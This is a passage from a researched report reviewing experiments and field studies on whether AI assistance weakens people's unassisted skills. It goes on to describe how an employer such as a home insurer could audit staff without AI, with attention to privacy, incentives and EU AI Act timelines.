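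The 124 participants, all American adults with degrees, first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, the researchers randomly assigned 42 of them to continue without AI, 43 to have cheap AI assistance (0.1 points per request) and 39 to have expensive assistance (0.18 points). Each request showed the correct position of one randomly chosen object, and each solved puzzle earned one point. In the third phase everyone worked alone again. Points were worth money throughout, so people had some reason to keep trying after they lost the AI.

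The main measure was the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. It rose from 2.03 in the first phase to 3.86 in the third among the 75 people who never asked for help, including 33 who could have. The 49 who did ask reached 3.42 in the third phase.

Wu and colleagues then used each person's speed in the second phase to predict their speed in the third. On average, the predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had used AI (about 3.64 predicted, 3.42 achieved alone) and 0.15 too low for everyone else.

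The figure of 0.22 depends partly on the mix of people in the experiment. The researchers fitted one line to both groups, and the errors around such a line must balance out, so a line that overestimates one group underestimates the other. An employer is more likely to use a rule from before AI, such as "people who clear this many cases a day can pass the test." The nearest equivalent is a line fitted only to people who worked alone, which would have overestimated AI users by roughly the whole difference between the two errors, 0.37 objects per minute, or 11 percent of what they actually achieved.

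The researchers also looked at how much thinking people did for themselves. For each puzzle they calculated the share of time a person spent working before first asking for help, which they called the solo share. If the person never asked, it was 100 percent. They then estimated each person's underlying ability in the first and third phases from accuracy and speed, and modelled the change as

expected change = α₀ + α₁ × initial ability + α₂ × solo share.

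People who worked alone for longer tended to improve more, with an estimated α₂ of 0.125 in standardized units (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.246). An extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy at the end and 2.5 percent faster answers. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests for help, they found no relationship. Someone who asks for three hints after trying hard may learn more than someone who asks for three at the start, and the number of requests doesn't distinguish between them.

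That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers randomized the price of help, not its use, and people who waited longer to ask for help may have been more determined or quicker to learn. Solo share was also 100 percent for the 75 people who never asked for help, so much of the analysis again compares people who used AI with people who didn't.

The randomized comparisons avoid this problem but are less conclusive. Between the first and third phases, speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is consistent with AI use slowing learning. But the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is significant only at the 10 percent level in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that AI helped. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. The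 group with cheap help also made twice as many requests as the group with expensive help, 6.67 against 3.33, but that difference is also significant only at the 10 percent level.

The groups differed more clearly in how long they took. In the final phase, the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for the group without AI, and the two were about equally accurate. The group with expensive help took only 87 seconds, so a little AI use did not seem to slow people down.

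The assistant in this experiment was a simulation that never made a mistake and never explained anything, so people didn't need to check its work and couldn't learn from it as they might from a chatbot. On its own, the experiment would be weak evidence for judging a workforce, so the best reason to take the overestimate seriously is that it is consistent with the other experiments. The AI users also improved a good deal between the first and third phases, so they appear to have learned less than they might have rather than lost a skill.

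### When people learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect with ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. All the students had a short introductory text and could search the web, but only half could use AI. About 70 percent of that half used it, mostly to have concepts explained.

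Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others on a test taken without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead, although that result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent significance threshold (p = 0.068). These figures compare everyone who had access to AI with everyone who didn't, so students' choices about whether to use it can't explain the difference.

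Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain. Students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and the gain fell to 0.15 SD when the analysis excluded everyone who admitted it. The researchers found no violations in the second session, so the later gain, though smaller, is better evidence of learning.

The students' essays show that assisted work can be misleading for some people and not others. Students with access to AI wrote essays that were 0.34 SD better on average than the control group's, and the essays they wrote without AI a week later were still 0.24 SD better. The researchers also read the chat logs and identified students who had simply had the AI do the work. These students' essays were 1.50 SD better than the control group's with AI, but slightly worse without it a week later. There were probably fewer than ten such students, however,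 and they too had chosen how to use the AI.

Other experiments have found benefits from AI designed to teach. Riva and colleagues describe a trial with 194 physics undergraduates in which an AI tutor produced larger learning gains in less time than a well-designed class. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which learners improved by 17 percent with mathematics hints written by ChatGPT and by about 2 percent with no help. Contractor and Reyes calculated an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies of AI and learning, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, so the average doesn't predict how much staff would learn with an ordinary chatbot.

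### What separates the good results from the bad

The table puts the main experiments side by side. Each result is a transfer effect relative to the alternative in the third column.

| Experiment | Help from the AI | Alternative | When the test came | Effect on unassisted performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Answers on request | Books and notes | Same session | −0.2 SD |
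| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | Books and notes | Same session | About zero |
| Liu and colleagues, larger fractions experiment | Answers on request | No AI | Immediately | −0.20 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code and explanations | No AI | Immediately | −0.74 SD |
| Wiles and colleagues | ChatGPT, with training | Training in other resources | After the tasks | No clear difference |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap help | Part of the answer | No AI | After a short break | Smaller improvement, but uncertain |
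| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary chatbots | Web and reading | Immediately and a week later | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |

The type of help matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Middlebury students could also have asked for finished answers. Their instructions may have made a difference. They had a fixed amount of time, knew that their task was to learn, and could win money for doing well on the test. Those with AI worked for as long as the others but spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were told to finish quickly and received a flat fee. Most workplaces are more like the programmers' experiment, since employers usually pay people to get things done.

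The kind of skill probably matters too. A student who reads a chatbot's explanation of carbon capture will know more about it. But people learn to solve fractions or put clues together mainly by doing it, so an assistant that supplies the answer takes away the practice. A claims handler's job involves both kinds of skill. An AI might teach the handler about policies by explaining an obscure exclusion, but if it always works out the cause of the damage, the handler gets less practice at doing so.

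The strongest evidence for this account comes from experiments that randomize how people use the same AI, because keener people may otherwise choose to use it differently. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor and experiments that required some learners to take notes or follow a set sequence of prompts. In four, steering people towards doing the thinking themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the other two it made no clear difference. One of those two used written guidance, which made students less likely to paste questions into the AI but didn't improve their exam results. Telling people to use AI thoughtfully may therefore change how they use it without helping them learn more.

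### What these experiments leave open

Most of the experiments covered minutes or hours of AI use, and few tested anyone more than a week later. A small loss after ten minutes might grow over a year of daily use or disappear once people adjust, so multiplying it by the number of working days won't reliably give the yearly loss. In one of the longer experiments, which lasted three months, senior patent lawyers kept some of their gains when they worked without AI, but junior patent lawyers on average did not.

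The participants were also mostly learners. An experiment with programmers learning a new tool can show that AI makes them learn less, which is relevant to never-skilling and to new hires like Dev, but it can't show whether someone with twenty years' experience will lose a skill. The adults in the fractions experiments already knew the basics, but they are unlikely to have forgotten them in ten minutes, so those experiments provide little evidence about deskilling either.

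When people are tested right after the AI is removed, their scores depend on their motivation and how they adjust to the loss, as well as on their skill. The same would be true in a workplace audit. Liu and colleagues tried to account for part of this by giving the control group a sidebar of worked examples and then removing it too. But losing examples they had already seen is not much like losing an assistant that could supply every answer.

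Low motivation can't easily explain all the negative results, because the Turkish pupils did worse on an exam that counted towards their grades. An experiment could separate skill from motivation more directly by paying a random half of each group for correct answers. A second test a few days later would show whether the drop lasted only while people adjusted to working without the AI.

The experiments may also understate the effect of newer tools. Most used chatbots that people had to question step by step, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that writing those questions helped some programmers learn. They expect people to learn even less from AI agents that can carry out a whole task with little instruction.

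## Evidence from workplaces and courses

Several field studies have followed people who used AI for months in their own jobs or courses and also measured their work without it. None was designed as an audit test, but each can serve as one because it compares a measure that AI can raise with one taken without AI. The studies disagree about how unassisted performance changes, partly because they tested different skills.

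### A planned test of patent lawyers

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) studied 133 lawyers who write patent applications at 11 American firms. A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, the sentences that define what the patent will protect. The researchers gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the lawyers an AI writing tool for three months. The rest went without it until the study ended.

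*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the experiment, reports that 90 lawyers got the tool, called InFlow, and a control group of 43 used their usual legal software. InFlow could rewrite a chosen sentence, add a new one, comment on a draft as an editor or expert might, and look for inconsistencies.

The target measure was the quality of patent drafts. About 10 days into the study and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of an application from notes and drawings of a fictional invention, and only the AI group could use InFlow. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each draft without knowing whether its author had used AI. The AI group's drafts were 0.34 SD better the first time and 0.38 SD better the second. Junior lawyers (less than seven years' experience) gained more than senior ones.

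The audit came at the end, when everyone had to correct, without AI, a draft that the researchers had generated with AI and that contained many errors of substance and style. Patent lawyers look for "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly narrow a patent's protection. Spotting errors in a draft is a sensible skill to audit. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that American lawyers remain responsible for checking the accuracy of what they submit to the patent office, even if AI helped write it. A firm that files AI-assisted applications is therefore implicitly claiming that its staff can check them.

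Senior lawyers who had used AI for three months scored 0.45 SD higher on this review than senior lawyers who hadn't. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than other juniors, but more of them scored very well and more scored badly. The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026) puts the average advantage for all AI users at 0.32 SD. This fits the other results, because seniors made up 67 of the 91 people who completed the review, and an advantage of 0.45 SD for them and none for juniors would average 0.33 SD.

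The MIT economist David Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). The first half is well supported, but the evidence for the second comes from very few people. Only 24 juniors completed the unassisted review, and just 7 of them were in the control group. The difference between the junior groups therefore has a standard error of about 0.45 SD, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors'. Calculated from group sizes alone, the standard error of the seniors' advantage is about 0.26 SD, so the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to nearly a full SD. The researchers balanced the groups by experience within each firm, which may have made their estimates somewhat more precise than this.

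The two tasks also measured different skills. Nobody in the AI group had to draft an application alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the drafting gain would have disappeared without the tool. Dividing 0.32 by 0.38 would not give a meaningful estimate of the share of the gain that was inflated, because one figure comes from reviewing and the other from drafting. The results show that a firm could not safely use juniors' AI-assisted drafts to judge how well they would review someone else's draft.

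Another difficulty is that an AI system wrote the flawed draft. Lawyers who had spent three months with InFlow may have learned what AI tends to get wrong, which would help them with this draft but perhaps not with one by a human colleague. That skill would still be useful to someone who checks AI-written applications.

The researchers paid the lawyers by the hour to take the tests, but 42 of the 133 did not finish. Dropout rates were almost equal, at 31 percent in the AI group and 33 percent in the control group, but the lawyers who remained in each group may still have differed.

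Google built the tool and paid the study's direct costs. Its in-house lawyers helped write the grading criteria, the 11 firms all draft patents for it, and Autor's six co-authors are its employees. The graders didn't know who had used AI, which protects well against biased marking but not against a choice of task that happens to favour the tool's users.

### When customer-support AI failed

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the staggered introduction of an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents. According to a summary by Riva and colleagues, the target measure, problems resolved per hour, rose by 15 percent on average. The least skilled and experienced agents improved by 30 percent, while the most skilled became only a little faster and their quality declined slightly. System outages served as an accidental audit, and agents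 kept part of their gains during them.

An unplanned outage has much the same advantages as an embedded audit, because agents can't prepare for it and real customers are waiting. Employers can also use it easily, since the records already exist.

But an outage tests only the agents on shift and the customers who happen to contact them, which isn't a random sample of people or problems. If the system tends to fail when demand is highest, those customers may have unusual problems. Agents may also put difficult cases aside until the assistant is back, which would raise the number they resolve per hour. Anyone who found the job impossible and left before the outage won't be in the results. An employer should therefore compare each outage with similar shifts, and include problems that agents postponed or passed on.

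The length of an outage matters too. During a ten-minute failure, an agent may still remember the replies that the assistant suggested that morning. Performance on the third day of an outage would be better evidence of what the agent has learned, but most employers want to avoid outages that long.

Some of what the agents kept may also have come from ordinary experience rather than the assistant. A staggered rollout helps separate the two, because agents who get the assistant first can be compared with those who get it later.

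Agents plausibly learned something from the assistant. Its developers trained it on text from the best performers, and new agents who used it improved faster than they otherwise would have. These agents were, in effect, reading good answers to their own customers' questions all day.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can help by detecting suspicious areas. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at several centres performed without AI, before and after they began using it routinely. The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The target measure in this case would be the detection rate with AI, and the audit is the rate without it.

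The drop of six percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, which would be alarming if AI caused it. The study also looked at practising doctors rather than students, so it is some of the most direct evidence of possible deskilling. But Trattner objects that the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period, and Riva and colleagues agree that it doesn't show deskilling was the cause.

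A change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40 percent of high-risk patients and 15 percent of everyone else. If the proportion of high-risk patients fell from about 54 to 30 percent, the detection rate would fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent without any loss of skill. Such a large shift should be visible in patients' records, and researchers could adjust for it. A smaller shift could still explain part of the drop, particularly if doctors preferred to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas. Heavier workloads could also have contributed by leaving doctors less time to look.

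The most useful addition would be a group of centres that didn't adopt AI. If their detection rate fell by three points over the same period, only the other three points of the drop could reasonably be attributed to AI.

Even then, the cause might be a change in habits rather than lost ability. Doctors who are used to AI may search less carefully without it, although they could still find the same adenomas if they tried. The danger to patients is the same either way, but a reminder to slow down might fix a habit, whereas a lost skill would take retraining.

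### University grades with and without supervision

Average scores on unsupervised ability tests for job applicants barely changed after ChatGPT's release. University grades changed more, at least in courses that gave students many opportunities to use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed 507,076 student enrolments in 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025.

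Chirikov used syllabuses from just before ChatGPT's release to measure each course's exposure to AI, defined as the share of tasks that involved writing or coding, which AI does well. Before the release, grades in more and less exposed courses followed similar trends. Afterwards, the proportion of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none.

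That figure is easy to misread because almost no course is at either extreme. In the average course, writing and coding made up 24 percent of tasks, so the estimate implies a rise of about 3 points. The actual share of A grades rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025.

Higher grades could mean that AI helped students learn. To test this, Chirikov divided the courses by how much homework counted towards the final grade. Grades in homework-heavy courses were the target measure, and grades in courses that relied mostly on supervised exams and classwork were the audit. If students had become better, grades should have risen in both groups. In courses with little homework, the effect of full exposure to AI was only 1.7 points, which could easily have been due to chance. In homework-heavy courses, the effect was 16 points larger.

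This is good evidence that AI was doing some of the students' work. A course's exposure to oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student, had no effect on grades. But the evidence doesn't rule out some real learning. Students may learn more from AI when they have more homework to practise on, which would also produce bigger gains in homework-heavy courses. The estimate for courses with little homework is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about −7 to +11 points. Teachers who adjust their grade boundaries each year could hide a change in ability in either direction.

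Another problem with using final grades as an audit is that each grade usually combines homework and exams, so the data can't show whether the same student did better on one and worse on the other.

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, came closer to measuring a transfer effect. They compared two groups of courses at a leading Israeli university. In the first, presentations and work done at home made up at least 40 percent of the grade, and in the second, at most 10 percent. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the first group rose by roughly one point out of 100 relative to the second.

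Hausman and colleagues then compared the second-year grades of students who had started university before ChatGPT with those of students who had had AI from the beginning. Early experience with AI was associated with grades 0.9 points higher in later courses where students could use it. In supervised courses, grades were 0.5 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to +0.2. This second result is too uncertain to support their conclusion that AI use undermines basic skills. Better AI models may also explain part of the gain in the other courses, since students who started later had newer ones.

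Their analysis also shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. The apparent drop in supervised courses was 9.2 points before they adjusted for differences between courses, such as size, department and level, and about half a point afterward. An employer that compared handlers on easy claims with handlers on difficult ones could make an equally large error.

### Chinese pupils' homework and exams

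The strongest sign of long-term harm comes from Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who used 30 months of data on 26,811 pupils in Chinese secondary schools. Trattner reports that pupils' homework scores rose after they started using AI, but their closed-book exam scores fell. They also did worse on entrance exams in the longer run.

This study has homework and closed-book exam results for the same pupils, which makes the divergence easier to interpret than differences between university courses. Homework is the target measure and the exam is the audit. The exam isn't low-stakes, and pupils and teachers prepare for it, so it may overstate how well pupils know the subject. But it is a good audit of homework because pupils have to take it without AI.

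The researchers couldn't control which pupils used AI, so they compared pupils who had just started using it with pupils who hadn't started yet. This method assumes that the two groups' scores would otherwise have changed in similar ways. That assumption fails if something else in a pupil's life leads to both AI use and lower exam scores. For example, a pupil who loses interest in school might start copying homework from a chatbot and also stop studying for exams. Homework scores would then rise and exam scores fall, even if the AI had done no harm.

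Researchers can check whether pupils' scores were already falling before they adopted AI. This would reveal a slow decline, but not a sudden loss of interest in the month they started using it. Randomly assigning pupils to use AI or not would solve the problem, though few schools would agree to that for 30 months.

### Why the results differ

The table lists what each study compared.

| Study | Target measure | Audit | Comparison | Unassisted result |
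|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Patent drafts written with AI | Correcting a flawed draft alone | Random control group | Better for seniors, unclear for juniors |
| Customer-support agents | Problems resolved per hour with AI | The same measure during outages | Work before AI | Part of the gain remained |
| Colonoscopies | Detection rate with AI | Detection rate without AI | Examinations before AI | Lower |
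| Chirikov | Grades in homework-heavy courses | Grades in courses with little homework | Courses less exposed to AI | No clear change |
| Hausman and colleagues | Grades in courses with work done at home | Grades in supervised courses | Students who started before ChatGPT | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Chinese pupils | Homework scores | Closed-book exams | Pupils yet to start using AI | Lower |

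The findings disagree partly because the studies made different comparisons. The support agents did better during outages than they had before AI, while the Chinese pupils did worse than similar pupils who had not yet started using it. The same person could do better than they did before AI and still do worse than a similar person who had not started using it.

The type of assistance probably explains more. The colonoscopy AI helps spot adenomas, which is the skill the audit tested. A pupil who gets homework answers from AI misses the practice that homework is meant to provide. Patent lawyers, by contrast, still had to read and correct InFlow's output, so the tool may have given them more practice at reviewing, the skill their audit tested. Support agents also had to read the assistant's suggestions and could learn from the good ones.

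This explanation fits the short experiments, in which people who used AI to understand the material tended to do better than those who used it to get answers. However, it is an after-the-fact explanation that these studies were not designed to test. If it is right, the patent lawyers would have looked less impressive in an audit that required them to write a draft alone.

Seniority can't be the whole explanation. Experience seemed to help the patent lawyers, perhaps because they already knew what a good claim looks like and could learn from the AI's suggestions and mistakes, while beginners may simply have accepted them. But practising doctors appeared to get worse. Knowing what an adenoma looks like may not help much if the doctor has lost the habit of searching for it. Beginners may also learn more easily from examples in customer support than in patent law, where it is often hard to tell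 from the text why a particular wording is good.

The length of a study could also matter. Three months may be enough to learn from a new tool but not to lose a skill built up over ten years. The Chinese study lasted ten times as long as the patent trial, and some of its worst results came from exams that pupils took later. No study here followed professionals for several years. The tools also change during a study. Google updated InFlow several times during the patent trial, including the model behind its chat function.

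The patent trial is the only one of the six with random assignment, and it has one of the most favourable results. Bias may therefore have made some of the other results look worse than they should. But the trial's participants weren't typical. Park reports that the researchers invited 24 firms, of which 11 took part, and that the firms recommended the lawyers. If they recommended people who were especially capable or keen to learn, ordinary staff might gain less.

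### Designs an organization could copy

The patent trial is the best model for an organization that hasn't yet introduced its AI to everyone. The home insurer probably can't train all its handlers in the same week, so it could choose at random who goes first and use the others as a control group while they wait. Giving the AI to two-thirds of the handlers, as in the patent trial, reduces precision only slightly. With 90 handlers, the standard error is 6 percent larger with a split of 60 and 30 than with an even split.

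The insurer could also improve on the trial by testing everyone without AI beforehand. The researchers' registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), had lawyers review drafts in both rounds of testing, but the only unassisted review Park describes came at 90 days. An earlier one would have helped show whether juniors with AI had stayed at the same level or improved at the same rate as the control group.

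In the second part of the same plan, which used real work, Google's patent lawyers were to compare applications written during the trial with at least five earlier ones from each firm, without knowing which group had produced them. An insurer could make a similar comparison using its archived claims decisions to see whether the gain on test cases matches the gain in ordinary work, where people have more time, more information and more distractions.

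New hires could take part in a slightly different experiment. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes one with medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital, who learned to diagnose cancer from scans. The researchers separately varied whether people had AI during training and whether they had it during the later task, which produced four groups. The insurer could use the same arrangement in its induction course:

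| | Tested without AI | Tested with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 50 | 80 |
| Trained with AI | 45 | 88 |

In these made-up results, new hires who trained with AI score 45 without it and the others score 50, so the transfer effect of training with AI is −5 points. When both groups have AI, those who trained with it score 8 points higher, so the training has made them better at using it. Their tool-removal cost is 43 points, compared with 30 for those who trained without AI. An insurer would choose AI-based training if it tested everyone with AI, but not if it tested everyone without it. The right choice depends on which capability claim matters more for the job.

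If everyone already has the AI, the insurer can still record when each outage began and ended, who was working and what happened to every open claim. Collecting this data takes almost no effort, but switching the AI off for randomly chosen claims gives a much better sample.

Chirikov's method could help an organization that has years of performance records but has never run a test. The insurer might divide its claims by how well the AI handles them, and by whether the handler decides at a desk with AI or on a visit to the customer's home without it. If quality has risen sharply for desk decisions on the claims that AI handles best, but not for similar decisions during visits, the AI is a more likely cause than greater skill among the handlers. This comparison works only if visits and desk decisions involve similar claims and the insurer marks both kinds of decision in the same way.

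The colonoscopy comparison is the easiest to copy, since it needs only unassisted results from before and after the AI was introduced. But an insurer that uses it should also collect results from a branch or partner company without the AI, to detect other causes of any change in results, such as harder claims or new policy rules.

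## Acting on audit results without raising the stakes

Whichever design the insurer uses, acting carelessly on the results can spoil the next audit. If handlers miss a promotion or their manager loses a bonus because of a low score, they will prepare for the test, and later scores will be a poorer guide to what they can do.

### Matching the response to the result

The insurer should look at the level of unassisted performance before its trend. The fallback claim requires handlers to decide 80 percent of ordinary cases correctly. If their accuracy falls from 92 to 86 percent, they have lost some skill, but the outage plan still works. Another year with the same drop would bring them to the limit. If their accuracy stays at 55 percent, the plan is unsound even though nobody has got worse.

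The table covers the three main patterns when assisted performance has risen.

| Unassisted performance | What it supports | What to check first | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Staff can do more alone than before, though not necessarily because of the AI | Easier or leaked cases, secret AI use, absence of weaker staff | None |
| Flat | The gain in output came from the tool | Whether similar people without AI improved, and whether the test could have detected a fall | None if the level meets the claim; otherwise changed assistance or more staff able to take over |
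| Down | Staff do worse alone than before | Lower effort, harder cases, turnover | Practice without AI, plus a limit on delegation if mistakes are dangerous |

A rise deserves the same checks as a fall, though managers will be less inclined to look for reasons to doubt good news.

A flat result needs no response if the handlers are experienced and already meet the claim. It is more worrying among new hires, who ought to be improving, and the insurer may need to change how the AI helps them. Riva and colleagues suggest having people make a first attempt before the AI assists, but only where they are still building competence, since elsewhere this may just slow the work. According to BCG, Shell already requires junior staff to frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis before they use AI to refine it. BCG says early results include better questions and faster progress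 towards independent work, but gives no figures or comparison group.

Riva and colleagues also propose requiring an independent judgment only from people whose initial competence is below a set threshold. Using audit scores to decide who falls below it would turn the audit into an individual test. The insurer could use experience instead and have everyone in their first two years decide a case before seeing the AI's draft.

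If unassisted performance has fallen, handlers need practice on the elements where they did badly. The practice cases must differ from the audit cases, or the insurer will be coaching its staff for the next audit. The insurer should also give the practice to a random half of the handlers first, so it doesn't credit the training with a recovery that would have happened anyway. For the checking claim, BCG describes companies that put false statements and unexpected answers into training exercises to see how people respond.

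Limiting delegation has a bigger drawback. If the AI no longer works out the cause of damage, handlers will get regular practice at it, but customers will get more wrong decisions in the meantime. This makes sense only for skills the insurer must keep. Riva and colleagues would choose these by their strategic importance and by how serious their loss would be if the system failed.

More practice won't help much if the score fell because veterans retired. The insurer then needs more people who can take over in an outage, perhaps a reserve of ten handlers who regularly work without AI. With 50,000 claims a year and 40 handlers, each handler decides about five claims a day. At half speed, ten handlers would get through only about 125 claims in a five-day outage, so they would have to prioritize the urgent ones.

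### How an audit decays

Managers have good reason to want individual results. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Mealha, 2026) reports on a survey of 9,684 workers, in which 52 percent said AI had made them look more experienced than they were and 19 percent said AI-assisted work had contributed to a promotion. The survey came from Use.AI, which sells access to AI models, and relied on self-reports. Still, a manager who can't tell from finished work who is ready for promotion will be tempted to look at the audit.

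Campbell's law would then apply to the audit too. Suppose the insurer gives six of its 60 cases to each of 40 handlers and announces that the scores will affect pay. Five colleagues who compare notes afterwards could learn up to half the cases. At the next audit, handlers might recognize a third of the cases and get 95 percent of those right, while their success rate on the rest has fallen from 70 to 60 percent. Their average would be about 72 percent, so the insurer would see a small improvement even though its staff had become considerably worse. Handlers would also have more reason to use AI secretly, and managers would have more reason to find excuses for their weakest staff.

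Consequences other than money can also raise the stakes of an audit. A team that loses its AI or has to give up a Saturday for training after a bad result will try to avoid another bad result. But a manager whose department gets extra staff after a low score has a reason to want low scores. The insurer can weaken both incentives by deciding on its responses before the audit and applying them to the whole department, not only to the teams that did worst.

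Even well-meant changes to evaluation can backfire. BCG reports that Salesforce's leaders revised its evaluation frameworks while introducing new technology, and found that this made employees anxious and distorted their performance. The leaders then kept the timing of evaluations stable and changed what they rewarded.

Decay in an audit is hard to notice because the audit is meant to check the other measures. One way to detect it is to include some new cases each year and compare scores on them with scores on the reused ones. If outsiders find the two sets equally difficult but the insurer's handlers score ten points higher on the reused cases, those cases have probably leaked.

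### Keeping results away from personnel decisions

The safest way to report audit results is as a single average for the department. A result for a team of five is effectively a result for its manager, who may then pressure the team before the next audit.

Averages can also reveal individual scores if the insurer publishes too many of them. Suppose the average for 40 handlers is 65 percent, and a second table gives the average without the only part-timer as 65.5 percent. Anyone can work out that the part-timer scored 45.5 percent, since 40 × 65 − 39 × 65.5 = 45.5. The insurer should set a minimum group size and check that subtracting one published group from another never leaves a group smaller than that.

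Testing a random sample of handlers saves money and also protects them. If a larger insurer tests 40 of its 200 handlers, most have no score for a manager to look up. Replacing half the sample each time would keep some of the precision that comes from retesting the same people, without testing anyone indefinitely. The insurer should also retire cases after one or two uses, except for a small secret set that it reuses to compare results across years.

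Retesting requires matching each person's results across tests. Someone outside the claims department could give each handler a code, keep the list that links codes to names, and destroy it after the comparison. Riva and colleagues want human resources to share responsibility for monitoring whether AI is eroding competence, but that department also handles promotions and dismissals, so it should see only group results. The insurer should not promise absolute secrecy, because a court might order it to hand over whatever records still exist.

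### When individual tests make sense

A group average offers little protection where one person's failure could kill someone. If 19 control-room operators each handle 95 percent of simulated emergencies correctly and a twentieth handles 40 percent, the average is still about 92 percent. The weakest operator could still be alone on the night shift when an emergency happens. Nuclear operators take individual tests for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to anyone who must take over from an AI immediately and without help.

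A test that judges individuals needs far more tasks per person than a group audit. Suppose the insurer used its six cases to judge individuals and set the pass mark at five. A handler who can decide 80 percent of cases correctly would fail about a third of the time, and one who can decide only 60 percent would pass nearly a quarter of the time. Where colleagues or later checks can catch one person's mistakes, individual testing is hard to justify, because a test long enough to be fair is expensive.

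A high-stakes individual test also becomes a target measure, even when it is necessary. An organization that uses a licensing test to identify operators who shouldn't work alone should therefore keep a separate low-stakes audit, with different tasks, to check whether rising pass rates reflect real skill.

### AI-free tests in hiring

Several employers already use high-stakes versions of the unassisted test when they hire, as their published rules show. Gartner forecast that half of all organizations would require AI-free assessments, but the forecast is not evidence that they do.

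Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks candidates to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless told otherwise. Fidelity's *AI Guidelines for Candidates* sets a similar rule for assessments and interviews, and the firm may disqualify anyone who breaks it. Avature, which makes recruitment software, bars AI from a logical reasoning test because it wants to see how candidates think.

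Sonar, a developer of code-checking tools, makes the clearest claim about capability. It encourages engineers to use AI in their work and in much of the hiring process, but it also gives them a very simple problem to solve without AI, to check whether they can do basic coding on their own. This is a sensible use of a narrow test because it checks for a minimum skill and leaves the rest of the process to show how well someone works with AI.

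Some employers are instead starting to allow AI in interviews. Google planned to let software engineering candidates use an approved AI assistant from the second half of 2026, according to Moneywise's *‘Like asking a kid to take a math test without a calculator’*. Results from such interviews support a claim about what candidates can produce with AI, since most of these engineers will have it at work.

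All these rules concern hiring. In a related example, managers at CNIL, the French data protection authority, use performance reviews to assess whether employees can challenge AI output as well as use it. BCG says this has helped sustain critical thinking but doesn't describe any measurement.

Using hiring scores as the baseline for a later audit would create a false impression of deskilling. Applicants prepare and try hard because they want the job, and the employer hires the ones who score best, some of whom were lucky that day. Their scores would probably be lower in a low-stakes test a year later even if their skills hadn't changed. The employer needs to measure a new baseline after hiring, under the same conditions as the later audit.

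### Consent, consultation and the law

Before the first audit, the insurer should tell staff why it is testing them, what it will record and who will see the results. It should also ask staff representatives to comment on the design, since they may spot ways managers could misuse it. Asking each handler for consent is not enough, because many people would find it hard to refuse their employer. In the European Union, results that someone can trace to a person are personal data, even if a code replaces the name.

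The people who oversee high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act need competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, and national law may also require consultation.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 2026, set two new dates:

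| Type of high-risk AI | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Most of these rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026. Systems in use before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

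The amending law also softened the separate AI literacy duty, which already applies. Organizations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course might therefore satisfy the duty without showing that anyone can oversee a high-risk system.

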